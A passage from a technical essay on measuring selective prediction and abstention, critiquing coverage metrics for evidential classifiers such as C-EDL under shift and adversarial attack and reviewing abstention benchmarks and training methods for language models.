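The attacked images appear to be the shifted ones, such as pictures of clothing altered so that a digit classifier answers them. Barker and colleagues illustrate the attack with a FashionMNIST image whose evidence under EDL grows with the attack until the network treats it as familiar. EDL's answer rates also suggest that the attacked images are not digits. When the change to each image is limited to 0.1, EDL answers 1.16% of the attacked images, close to its 2.52% for unaltered clothing images. It answers 96.61% of clean digits, and so small a change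 could hardly make it refuse almost all of them.

Refusing is therefore the right response, except for the digits in EMNIST. But the results don't cover attacks that turn a 3 into an 8 or make the program refuse a legible 3.

The attack is also poorly suited to its purpose because it raises the classification loss, while an attacker who wants the model to answer instead of abstaining needs to lower the uncertainty score. As Barker and colleagues describe it, the attack is not adaptive, because it does not account for C-EDL's random alterations or its conflict score.

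In several cases, the methods answered a smaller share of attacked images than of unaltered ones. On SVHN, C-EDL's coverage falls from 4.69% to 1.25% under attack, and S-EDL's falls from 10.40% to 3.32%. C-EDL's coverage also falls on CIFAR-100 (from 9.61% to 3.17%) and EMNIST (from 8.93% to 1.41%). An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so C-EDL's worst-case coverage on SVHN is at least 4.69%.

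The limit was 1.0 for the MNIST pairs and 0.1 for the others, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a digit-sized image, a distance of 1.0 changes each pixel by about 9 of the 255 brightness steps. A distance of 0.1 spread over a CIFAR-sized photograph changes each pixel by less than half a step. Barker and colleagues chose the smaller limit because natural images need less change to mislead a network, but the CIFAR-10 results therefore reflect only very faint alterations.

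They also varied the attack on MNIST with FashionMNIST. Each cell gives adversarial coverage in percent for EDL and then C-EDL.

| Attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 1.16, 1.04 | 1.51, 0.33 | 52.21, 15.51 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 2.53, 1.01 | 2.10, 1.13 | 4.36, 0.67 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 1.72, 1.53 | 0.63, 0.49 | 0.20, 0.14 |

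The methods differ widely in only one of the nine cells, which is the one the main comparison uses. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and changes every pixel by the full limit, so at a limit of 1.0 it can turn black pixels white. Salt-and-pepper noise sets random pixels to black or white without using the network, and more of it makes the images easier to refuse. C-EDL has the lowest coverage in five of the cells, although Barker and colleagues state that it has the lowest in all nine. In the other four, R-EDL or the dropout version of C-EDL is lower by less than half a point.

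### Other scores and the area under the curve

The main comparison uses differential entropy for abstention instead of K/S. Differential entropy measures how widely the Dirichlet distribution is spread. Barker and colleagues repeated the first MNIST experiment with two other scores, total evidence and mutual information. They compute total evidence as S, so it ranks inputs exactly as K/S does. Mutual information is the entropy of the expected probabilities minus the average entropy under the Dirichlet distribution.

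| Adversarial coverage (%) | Differential entropy | Total evidence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 52.21 | 43.41 | 49.13 |
| S-EDL | 48.80 | 42.18 | 43.79 |
| DA-EDL | 28.74 | 39.95 | 43.19 |
| C-EDL | 15.51 | 14.28 | 17.62 |

C-EDL leads with all three scores, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the score. DA-EDL is far ahead of S-EDL with differential entropy and level with it on mutual information. The choice of score can affect shifted coverage even more. Averaging over dropout runs without the conflict adjustment gives 7.55% with differential entropy but 38.32% with total evidence. This experiment varies the score but keeps the same rule for choosing the threshold and the same shifted images used to choose it.

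On their conference slides, Barker and colleagues report the AUROC, which needs no threshold, for MNIST with FashionMNIST. The AUROC for separating clean from shifted images is 0.9842 with EDL and 0.9984 with C-EDL. For separating clean from attacked images, it is 0.9659 with EDL and 0.9830 with C-EDL.

C-EDL again does better than EDL, but the gap under attack looks much smaller in AUROC than in the coverages. Subtracting the AUROC from 1 gives adversarial coverage averaged over all clean coverages. That average is 3.4% for EDL and 1.7% for C-EDL, compared with 52.21% and 15.51% at the chosen thresholds. If the slides use the same scores and the same attack, EDL's adversarial coverage must be very low over most of the curve and climb steeply just before the study's threshold, where clean coverage is 96.61%. Above that clean coverage, adversarial coverage is at least 52.21%, which contributes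 at least 1.8 of the 3.4 points. That leaves at most 1.6 points for all the lower clean coverages, where the average is therefore at most 1.7%.

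## How the ranking of methods depends on the threshold

If one method has lower shifted coverage than another at every clean coverage, it is better at every threshold. If their curves of shifted coverage against clean coverage cross, which method is better depends on the threshold. Suppose two methods, A and B, both have normally distributed uncertainty scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean inputs. On shifted inputs, the scores are also normally distributed, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for A, and mean 2.5 and standard deviation 2 for B.

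| Threshold | Clean coverage | Shifted coverage, A | Shifted coverage, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| 1.64 | 95% | 36% | 33% |
| 1.50 | 93% | 31% | 31% |
| 1.28 | 90% | 24% | 27% |
| 0.84 | 80% | 12% | 20% |
| 0.00 | 50% | 2% | 11% |

Method B's scores on shifted inputs are higher on average but more spread out. Many exceed even a very loose threshold, so B rejects more shifted inputs at 99% clean coverage. Others lie among the clean scores and would exceed only a very strict threshold, so B rejects fewer at 80%.

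The AUROC for separating clean from shifted inputs is 0.92 for A and 0.87 for B. AUROC averages performance over all clean coverages, and B does better than A only at clean coverages above 93%, a small part of the range. B is still the better choice for someone who needs to answer 95% of clean inputs.

Suppose a study picks each method's threshold by maximising clean coverage minus shifted coverage. It would report 84% clean and 16% shifted coverage for A, and 91% and 28% for B. A is better at both clean coverages. At 84%, A would answer 16% of shifted inputs and B would answer 23%; at 91%, A would answer 25% and B would answer 28%. But a reader couldn't tell this from the study's four numbers, and might choose B for its higher clean coverage.

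### Refusing at random as a baseline

Comparing methods at matched clean coverage solves this problem, and anyone who has the scores can do it easily. A published table usually gives only one set of coverages per method, but readers can still use it for a rough check.

Suppose a program has clean coverage C, shifted coverage S and adversarial coverage V. Each time an input passes the threshold, the program now answers with probability r and otherwise refuses at random. On average, its coverages become

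clean = r · C, shifted = r · S, adversarial = r · V

With r = 0.8, a program's coverage might fall from 95% to 76% on clean inputs, from 36% to 29% on shifted inputs and from 50% to 40% on adversarial inputs. The last two results look better, although the change uses no new information about any input. Selective risk stays the same on average, because the program withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate.

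A method with clean coverage C can be compared with a rival that has lower clean coverage C′ by multiplying the method's other coverages by r = C′/C. This gives the coverages the method would have if it randomly refused enough inputs to match the rival's clean coverage. If the rival's shifted coverage is at least as high as the method's scaled shifted coverage, the rival has shown no improvement beyond what random refusal would give the method. A quicker way to make the same comparison is to compare the two methods' ratios of shifted to clean coverage, S/C, because random refusal doesn't change this ratio.

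A rival method must beat random refusal to be better than method A, but that isn't enough. A stricter threshold usually does much better than random refusal because it removes the answers with the highest uncertainty, and a useful score puts more of the shifted inputs among them. Method A answers 36% of shifted inputs at 95% clean coverage. Lowering clean coverage to 80% by random refusal would reduce this to 30%, while a stricter threshold reduces it to 12%. A rival that answers 20% of shifted inputs at 80% clean coverage would beat random refusal but still be worse than A.

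### The published comparison at matched clean coverage

Barker and colleagues compared their add-on C-EDL with other evidential methods whose clean coverages differed. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers (SVHN) as the shifted data, the ordinary evidential network EDL answers 67.34% of clean images and C-EDL answers 54.70%. Randomly refusing enough of EDL's answers to match C-EDL's clean coverage would multiply EDL's coverages by 54.70/67.34, or 0.81.

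For several methods, the table's "stricter" columns estimate what each would achieve with a stricter threshold. The estimates assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread on clean, shifted and attacked images. Under this assumption, EDL's two reported coverages imply that its clean and shifted means are 1.68 standard deviations apart. A threshold that gives 54.70% clean coverage lies 0.12 standard deviations above the clean mean, so shifted coverage would be Φ(0.12 − 1.68), or 5.9%.

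| Data and method | Shifted, reported | Shifted, random | Shifted, stricter | Adversarial, reported | Adversarial, random | Adversarial, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, SVHN, at 54.70% clean** | | | | | | |
| EDL | 10.91 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 20.00 | 16.2 | 12.0 |
| S-EDL | 10.40 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3.32 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| EDL++ | 6.59 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 2.35 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| C-EDL | 4.69 | | | 1.25 | | |
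| **Oxford Flowers, Deep Weeds, at 47.50% clean** | | | | | | |
| EDL | 8.87 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 13.57 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| R-EDL | 2.34 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C-EDL | 1.78 | | | 1.93 | | |

On CIFAR-10, C-EDL clearly performs better than EDL with extra inputs refused at random. Random refusal accounts for only 2.0 of the 6.2 points between the two methods' coverage on shifted inputs, and for 3.8 of the almost 19 points on adversarial inputs. The remaining differences are large compared with the variation between the ten runs. The standard deviation of coverage is 2.23 points for EDL and 1.00 for C-EDL on shifted inputs, and 6.89 and 0.56 on adversarial inputs.

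A stricter threshold might account for much more of C-EDL's lead over EDL on ordinary house numbers, about 5.0 of the 6.2 points. In that case, the lead would shrink to about one point on those inputs but remain large under attack. C-EDL's lead over S-EDL under attack would shrink to about half a point. EDL++, which is C-EDL without the conflict adjustment, would come within half a point of C-EDL on both measures.

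On the flower images, C-EDL does no better than R-EDL with random refusals added. If R-EDL randomly refused enough inputs to match C-EDL's clean coverage, it would answer 1.7% of shifted and 0.9% of attacked images, compared with 1.78% and 1.93% for C-EDL. These differences are too uncertain to establish that C-EDL is worse. C-EDL's standard deviations are 1.92 and 2.19 points, larger than its coverages, and R-EDL's are 1.64 and 0.78. With ten runs, the one-point difference under attack is only about 1.4 standard errors. But none of these figures favours C-EDL, and R-EDL as published answers 17 percentage points more of the clean images.

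Both adjustments are rough because they treat averages over ten runs as if they came from one network, and any flaws in the attack affect them too. The normality assumption is also doubtful. For MNIST with FashionMNIST, applying it to EDL's published coverages gives an AUROC of 0.996 on shifted images and 0.89 on attacked ones, whereas the conference slides by Barker and colleagues report 0.984 and 0.966. The estimates for a stricter threshold could therefore be too low or too high.

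If the slides' AUROC for that MNIST pair comes from the same scores and attack as the coverages, EDL answers at most 25% of attacked images at 90% clean coverage, while random refusal would leave 49% answered. By the earlier calculation, clean coverages below 96.61% account for at most 1.64 of the 3.41 points in EDL's average adversarial coverage. If EDL answered more than 25% of attacked images at 90% clean coverage, the range from 90% to 96.61% alone would account for more than 1.64 points.

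C-EDL's adversarial coverage is 15.51% at 94.18% clean coverage, so it is at most 15.51% at 90% clean coverage. The published figures therefore don't show which method is better at 90%. The 37-point gap in the main comparison may be largely limited to a narrow part of the curve.

### Thresholds tuned on the test shift

A study can also favour a method by tuning its threshold on the same kind of shift used in the test. For example, method A from the earlier example could face three shifts that move its mean score to 1, 2 and 4.

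| Mean score on shifted inputs | Clean and shifted coverage, threshold retuned | Clean and shifted coverage, threshold fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69%, 31% | 84%, 50% |
| 2 | 84%, 16% | 84%, 16% |
| 4 | 98%, 2% | 84%, 0.1% |

The retuned figures describe three programs. A deployed program has one threshold, so the right-hand column is closer to what its owner would see.

Retuning the threshold can also change how methods rank on clean data. Barker and colleagues tuned each threshold on validation images from the shifted dataset, and they paired CIFAR-10 with two such datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-100. DA-EDL, which scales down its outputs for unfamiliar features, answers 43.83% of clean CIFAR-10 images when the shifted dataset is SVHN. This is the lowest clean coverage of any method compared, including the C-EDL variants. When the shifted dataset is CIFAR-100, DA-EDL answers 66.98% of clean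 CIFAR-10 images, the highest of any method. Part of the change may be chance, because DA-EDL's clean coverage with SVHN has a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. But a threshold this unstable is also a reason not to rank methods by the result.

The same problem arises when researchers tune the score instead of the threshold. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well uncertainty methods separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from an equal number of artificially corrupted ones. The corruptions were at the second of five severity levels, which reduced the network's accuracy by 27%. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, performed best, but it was also the only method trained to detect corruptions of that severity. It lost its advantage at the third level.

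The lost lead means that the ranking at level two partly reflected which methods had been exposed to level-two corruption. This is not evidence that the method stopped working, since stronger corruption should be easier to detect. The method cannot separate correct from incorrect predictions on clean images, so a program that relied on it alone would gain little from abstaining on them.

Selection can also take a less obvious form. For methods that output a whole distribution over class probabilities, Mucsányi and colleagues considered 14 ways of reducing it to one number and used the best performer on each task. This is a fair way to measure what a method could achieve, but it is optimistic as a forecast for a new shift, since the user would have to pick one of the 14 in advance.

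### Accuracy among the answers

Many comparisons report accuracy only on the inputs that the program answered. Both this accuracy and coverage depend on the threshold, and neither is a good basis for comparison without the other.

In the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, DA-EDL has the highest clean coverage and EDL the third highest. Their answers per 100 clean images look different when accuracy is also considered.

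| Method | Clean coverage | Accuracy on answered images | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-EDL | 66.98% | 89.28% | 59.8 | 7.2 |
| EDL | 63.33% | 96.66% | 61.2 | 2.1 |

DA-EDL gives fewer right answers than EDL and more than three times as many wrong ones, so its extra coverage consists entirely of errors. Those errors raise its position when methods are ranked by clean coverage.

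Accuracy alone can also mislead, because a method can score well by answering few images. On the flowers, the version of C-EDL that uses Monte Carlo dropout is right on 100% of the images it answers, the best accuracy in the comparison, but it answers only 42.33% of them, the lowest clean coverage. DA-EDL has the lowest accuracy, 92.38%, but it gives 66 right answers per 100 flowers, compared with 42 for the dropout version. It also gives 5.4 wrong answers per 100, so which method is preferable depends on how harmful an error is.

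Accuracy at 100% coverage depends on the classifier, not the threshold, so readers could use it to check whether two methods started from equally good predictions. Barker and colleagues don't report it for CIFAR-10.

### Large percentages of small numbers

Barker and colleagues report headline reductions of about 55% and 90%. These are relative reductions, and ranking the results by them can give a different order from ranking by the number of answers prevented.

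| Attacked dataset (classifier trained on MNIST) | EDL | C-EDL | Relative reduction | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 7.81% | 1.41% | 82% | 6.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 52.21% | 15.51% | 70% | 36.7 |

EMNIST has the more impressive percentage, but C-EDL prevents almost six times as many answers on FashionMNIST.

The choice of denominator can also make a cost look small. On unaltered FashionMNIST images, C-EDL reduces shifted coverage from 2.52% to 2.00%, a relative reduction of 21%. Over the same digits, clean coverage falls from 96.61% to 94.18%, a relative reduction of only 2.5%. Expressed as refusals, though, the clean figure rises from 3.39% to 5.82%, an increase of 72%. If one in 100 inputs is an unaltered picture of clothing and the rest are digits, C-EDL prevents about half an answer on clothing per 10,000 inputs and refuses about 240 more digits. (The calculation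 leaves out attacks, which are the main reason to use C-EDL.)

Relative reductions in coverage, like other figures, should be compared at matched clean coverage. With CIFAR-10 as the clean data and SVHN as the shifted data, C-EDL's coverage on shifted inputs is 57% below EDL's published figure, 47% below EDL's after random refusal, and about 21% below a rough estimate for EDL with a stricter threshold.

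### Tied scores

Exact matching is impossible when many inputs share a score. Suppose five networks vote on each input, and the uncertainty is the number of networks that disagree with the majority. All five agree on 80% of clean inputs and four agree on another 12%. On shifted inputs, the shares are 30% and 25%. A threshold can then give 80% coverage on clean inputs and 30% on shifted inputs, or 92% and 55%, but nothing in between.

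At 90% clean coverage, a method with a continuous score answers 45% of shifted inputs. The voting method answers 30% of them if it requires a unanimous vote and 55% if it allows one dissenting vote, but neither comparison is fair because neither setting gives 90% clean coverage. The voting method can reach 90% by answering every unanimous input and a random five sixths of those with one dissenting vote. It then answers 30 + 25 × 5/6, or about 51%, of shifted inputs, so the continuous-score method does better at the same clean coverage.

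This is random refusal again, but only within the tied group. On a plot of the two coverages, it joins neighbouring operating points with a straight line. Counting a tie as half in AUROC relies on the same assumption.

Even scores that look continuous often tie. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds any probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to exactly 1, so a very confident network can give thousands of images the same maximum softmax probability. The order of these images in the data file can then affect the curve. Computing the score from the raw outputs, or from the logarithm of the uncertainty, usually avoids these ties.

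### Pooling scores from separately trained models

Researchers with small datasets may combine test predictions from several training runs into one curve. In five-fold cross-validation, for instance, they train five networks, each on four fifths of the data, and test each on the remaining fifth. Every input then has one held-out prediction, but the scores from the five networks may be on different scales.

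Suppose two networks each classify five images and get only their least confident one wrong.

| | Confidences, highest first | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Network 2 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.65 |

Each network ranks its predictions perfectly, so it can answer 80% of its images without an error, and its AURC is 0.04. Pooling the predictions puts the first network's error above all of the second network's predictions, which lowers error-free coverage to 40% and raises AURC to 0.095.

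*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* compares one network with an ensemble that averages that network's probabilities with those of a second network. The researchers trained each network five times and rescaled its confidence separately for every fold.

| | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| AURC, average of five folds | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| AURC, pooled | 0.0072 | 0.0020 |
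| Coverage before the first error, pooled | 18.3% | 72.8% |

The ensemble's AURC is about half the single network's when averaged over folds, but just over a quarter when the folds are pooled. Pooling raises the single network's AURC and slightly lowers the ensemble's. The researchers explain that pooling mixes confidences produced under different rescalings, and they base their statistical tests on the separate folds. The ensemble has the lower AURC in all five folds (p = 0.028), but they advise treating the p-value cautiously because the folds share training data.

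The paper's most striking result, the increase in error-free coverage from 18.3% to 72.8%, comes from the pooled predictions and depends on very few images. The single network's 18.3% means that the pooled list has about 168 right answers before the first wrong one. One confident mistake by any of the network's five versions sets that limit for all of them. Error-free coverage for each fold, and its range across folds, would have been more informative, because no hospital would run five networks behind one shared threshold.

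Averaging over runs can cause a milder version of this problem. If each run has its own threshold, the point defined by average clean coverage and average shifted coverage may not lie on any run's curve. Matching clean coverage within each run before averaging shifted coverage avoids this.

### One threshold or the whole curve

Anyone who deploys a program has to choose a threshold, even if the methods were compared by the area under a curve, which doesn't require one. A hospital that can review only 10% of its scans needs at least 90% coverage, so a method's high ranking at 40% coverage doesn't help it. On this view, methods should be compared at the coverage the hospital will use, because the area mostly averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

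Traub and colleagues accept a single threshold for applications but object to using one to judge methods in general, much as one wouldn't judge a medical test's overall ability by its sensitivity at a single specificity. A method's developer doesn't know which threshold its users will need. Using a single threshold also lets researchers pick one at which a favoured method wins after they have seen the results.

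When the curves of two methods cross, neither AUROC nor a comparison at a single clean coverage seems enough to rank them. A has the higher AUROC, but B is better for anyone who needs at least 95% clean coverage. Choosing B because it is better at 99% would be a mistake for someone operating at 80%. Averaged over clean coverages from 90% to 100%, shifted coverage is about 41% for A and 36% for B, so the average favors B, as do the comparisons at 95% and 99%. But the average also hides the crossing at 93%, and it would favor A if the range started low enough.

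The Pap smear results show another problem, which no choice of range solves. At full coverage, the ensemble makes 25 errors and the single network makes 31, but the ensemble misses 14 abnormal cells and the single network misses only 10. If missing an abnormal cell is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the single network is better at full coverage, even though its AURC is twice as high.

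Fixed operating points are easier to justify when the use is known, provided that someone chooses them before seeing the test results. For a general claim about methods, the full curves matter most. If the curves don't cross in the range that users care about, one can name the better method there without choosing a threshold. If they do cross, the comparison should report where they cross and which method is better on each side, with the area under each curve as a supplement.

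### A reporting protocol

A comparison by three coverages could avoid most of these problems with the following steps.

1. **Define the populations.** State whether the shifted inputs have correct labels among the known classes. For attacked inputs, give the starting images, the attacker's aim and knowledge, and the limit on the change.
2. **Fix the operating points in advance.** Choose several clean coverages, such as 90%, 95% and 99%, and set every method's threshold on held-out clean inputs. Use separate data to choose scores and settings, and keep the tested shifts and attacks out of both steps.
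3. **Count answers.** For each population and operating point, give right answers, wrong answers and refusals per 100 inputs. Add the classifier's accuracy without abstention.
4. **Include simple rivals.** Show what random refusal would achieve at the same clean coverage, and give the strongest existing method the same stricter threshold.
5. **Show the curves.** Plot shifted and adversarial coverage against clean coverage, and selective risk against coverage where labels exist. If an area summarises them, state its range.
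6. **Keep trained models separate.** Compute the coverages for each run, break ties at random, and report the mean and spread of the differences between methods.
7. **Give absolute changes.** Put percentage points beside every relative reduction, including the change in refusals on clean inputs.

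## Abstention in language models

Selective risk is harder to measure for language models than for image classifiers, whose labels only need to be compared with the correct ones. Scoring a language model's text means judging whether it is correct, and sometimes whether it is an answer at all. For free text, a string-matching program or a second language model usually does this, and its mistakes affect the measured selective risk.

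Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. They read 100 of their system's most confident errors on one set of trivia questions and found that 62 were acceptable, such as a phrase slightly longer than the reference. AURC gives confident errors the most weight, so overly strict grading distorts it most.

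### Scores for generated answers

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* notes that researchers have not settled on how to turn the probabilities of a whole text into an abstention score. Most scores come from token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or the confidence the model states in words.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities tends to give longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead gives both answers the same score.

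*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares such scores with self-verification, in which the model checks its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, self-verification raised a Qwen model's coverage at 10% error from 0.9% with the averaged score to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it lowered the same model's error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% with the averaged score to 39.5%, but the summed score did better still, at 37.5%.

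Agreement scores come from running the model several times. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) study programs that search for documents while they reason, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*. Their method rewords a search query or prompts the model to question an earlier step, lets it finish, and uses the share of final answers that match the original as confidence. They report that about three runs work about as well as ten runs with older methods. That saves computation, but a score from three runs has only four possible values, so a threshold on it can give at most four nonzero coverages.

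Stated confidence clusters on round numbers. In Ortiz's study of video questions, raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.92 cut coverage from 63.0% to 17.3%, presumably because the model gave a confidence of 0.9 on almost half of the questions. Reaching 40% coverage would have required breaking ties at random.

With any of these scores, coverage is the share of questions whose score passes the threshold. *LEMON* (2026) measures coverage in tokens instead. Its program stops writing the first time confidence in the next token falls below the threshold. If ten answers would each have been 100 tokens long and the program stops each after 60, token coverage is 60%, even though none of the answers is complete.

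(The conformal meaning of coverage also turns up here. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, use the word for 1 minus the abstention rate in their training objective, but their 90% coverage target concerns whether the output includes the correct label.)

### Refusals in words

A model can also abstain without any threshold, by writing "I don't know". Coverage is then the share of responses that the judge classifies as definite answers.

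Suppose a model refuses 30 of 200 answerable questions and 120 of 200 unanswerable ones. Its coverage is 85% on answerable questions and 40% on unanswerable ones, which gives a single point on the trade-off curve. When a threshold blocks an answer, a looser threshold can release it. When a model says "I don't know", there is usually no answer to release, so raising its coverage on answerable questions to 95% would require changing the prompt or the model and asking again, which could change the other answers too. Lowering its coverage is easy, because a score can block some of the remaining answers. A fair comparison with a threshold-based method therefore sets that method's threshold to give 85% coverage on answerable questions.

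Letting a model decide when to abstain may also produce an unwanted level of coverage. Ortiz's prompt told Gemini 2.0 Flash to abstain if the visual evidence was insufficient. With no confidence threshold, the program still answered 296 of 300 questions, and three of the four refusals were replies the software could not read. Ortiz recorded the model's own decision to abstain but relied on the confidence threshold to control coverage.

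### Questions from a new domain

A question from a new domain corresponds to covariate shift, because it has a correct answer that the model may well give. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. Each test mixed equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, which covered subjects such as news and trivia. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

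A single threshold on the highest answer probability (MaxProb) worked badly for this mixture because, at a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second program, called a calibrator, to predict whether an answer was right from the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. The calibrator's training data included questions from one new domain, but never from the new domain used in the test. The table averages results over all 20 such pairs of new domains.

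| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with BERT also trained on the known domain | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

These are coverages at a target risk, read off the test curve, so a threshold chosen in advance might miss the target.

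The calibrator abstained on more questions from unknown domains than MaxProb did, which helped in this test. Answering every SQuAD question and no others would have given 50% coverage at 81% accuracy, slightly better than MaxProb. The calibrator did better than that by also keeping some correct answers from the new domain. Part of its success may still come from detecting the domain, since its coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7% without passage length, which differs between datasets.

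### Unanswerable questions

Questions that can't be answered from the information given are the counterpart of semantic shift. Kamath and colleagues tested their scores on SQuAD 2.0, which adds such questions. With the best threshold for the task, the calibrator scored 54.0% and MaxProb 53.1%, while always giving the most common response scored 48.9%. The unanswerable questions look much like the answerable ones, so a score that works on unfamiliar text may fail to detect them.

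A digit classifier has no correct output for a picture of a cat, but a language model can respond correctly to an unanswerable question by pointing out a false premise or asking for a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts such replies as abstentions. One of its questions is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

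Their benchmark has 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which have false premises, no known answer, or missing essential context. For three of the mathematics and science datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not. The main metric is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, so coverage on these questions is 1 minus recall.

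Recall, the share of cases calling for abstention in which a model abstained, ranged from almost 100% on one dataset of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on one medical dataset. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters differed little on average. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. Giving one of them more tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed flat or fell. The reasoning often expressed doubt before a definite final answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

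Recall alone is not enough to judge abstention, because a model that refuses every question has perfect recall. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was generally high, but readers need both to calculate coverage on answerable and unanswerable questions. If half of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, 60% recall and 90% precision mean 300 appropriate refusals and about 33 needless ones. Coverage is then 40% on unanswerable questions and 93% on answerable ones.

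The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If it errs equally often in both directions, a true recall of 80% would be measured as 73% and one of 20% as 27%, so differences between models shrink by about a quarter. The sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, so the judge's accuracy on reasoning models' replies is somewhat uncertain. All the tested models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the recall figures are weak evidence about current models.

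*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but fail to refuse when it is not. If so, a score computed from those signals might distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems where the models' wording does not, and would have an adjustable threshold for abstaining.

### Asking newer models to keep or withdraw an answer

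Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested 20 models on 524 questions. For each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Withdrawn answers stay on record, so readers can see whether a refusal would have lost a correct answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best error-detection AUROC, 0.717. Its accuracy rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% at 30% coverage, while GPT-5.4's rose from 92.4% to 96.8%. But the two choices give only four levels of confidence, so many points on these curves depend on how the software orders tied questions.

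Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers. It was right on 94.3% of those and 94.4% of the ones it withdrew, so withdrawing answers did not improve accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 kept 18.1% of its answers, of which only 25.3% were right, while 98.6% of its withdrawn answers were right. Reversing its choices would have given 81.9% coverage with 1.4% risk, but discovering this requires labelled answers. These results come from a single-author preprint with one set of questions, and even Sonnet's AUROC varied from 0.485 to 0.965 between types of question.

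### Confidence with a third of the frames

Ortiz tested whether confidence falls when a model sees less of a video. With 6 frames instead of 15 to 18, Gemini's average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, and the median stayed at 0.9. Two other conditions used 6 frames from only the first or second half of the video. He also asked for a single-letter answer and computed confidence from the token probabilities of the five options.

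| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average probability of the chosen option | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% | 4.7 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% | 6.3 |
| 6, first half | 77.3% | 86.1% | 8.8 |
| 6, second half | 78.7% | 87.2% | 8.5 |

Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence, and suggests that it should have fallen in proportion to the lost frames. But a useful confidence score tracks the chance of being right, which barely changed when the six frames covered the whole video. With stated confidence, accuracy without a threshold fell by 3.8 points and average confidence by 2.8, and the error rate among answers at the threshold of 0.71 stayed near 9%. The half-video conditions support his conclusion better, because accuracy fell by four or five points and confidence by at most one. Even that evidence is only suggestive,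 because there were just 300 questions.

### Training a model for selective prediction

Luo and colleagues built AURC into a model's training. Their method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), has the model answer a batch of questions and state its confidence in each answer. It ranks the answers by confidence and gives each the weight that AURC would give an error at that rank, multiplied by the number of answers. The reward is this weight for a correct answer and its negative for a wrong one. With four answers, the weight ranges from 0.25 for the least confident to 2.08 for the most confident. AURC penalises only errors, so the researchers added the reward for correct answers so that the model could learn from those too.

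The table compares RLSR with two other training methods, one that rewards only correct answers and one that also rewards calibration, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on questions that require combining several facts. "New" refers to six other datasets.

| Training reward | AURC, familiar | Accuracy at 10% coverage, familiar | AURC, new | Accuracy at 10% coverage, new |
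|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 59.1% |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 52.6% |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 62.0% |

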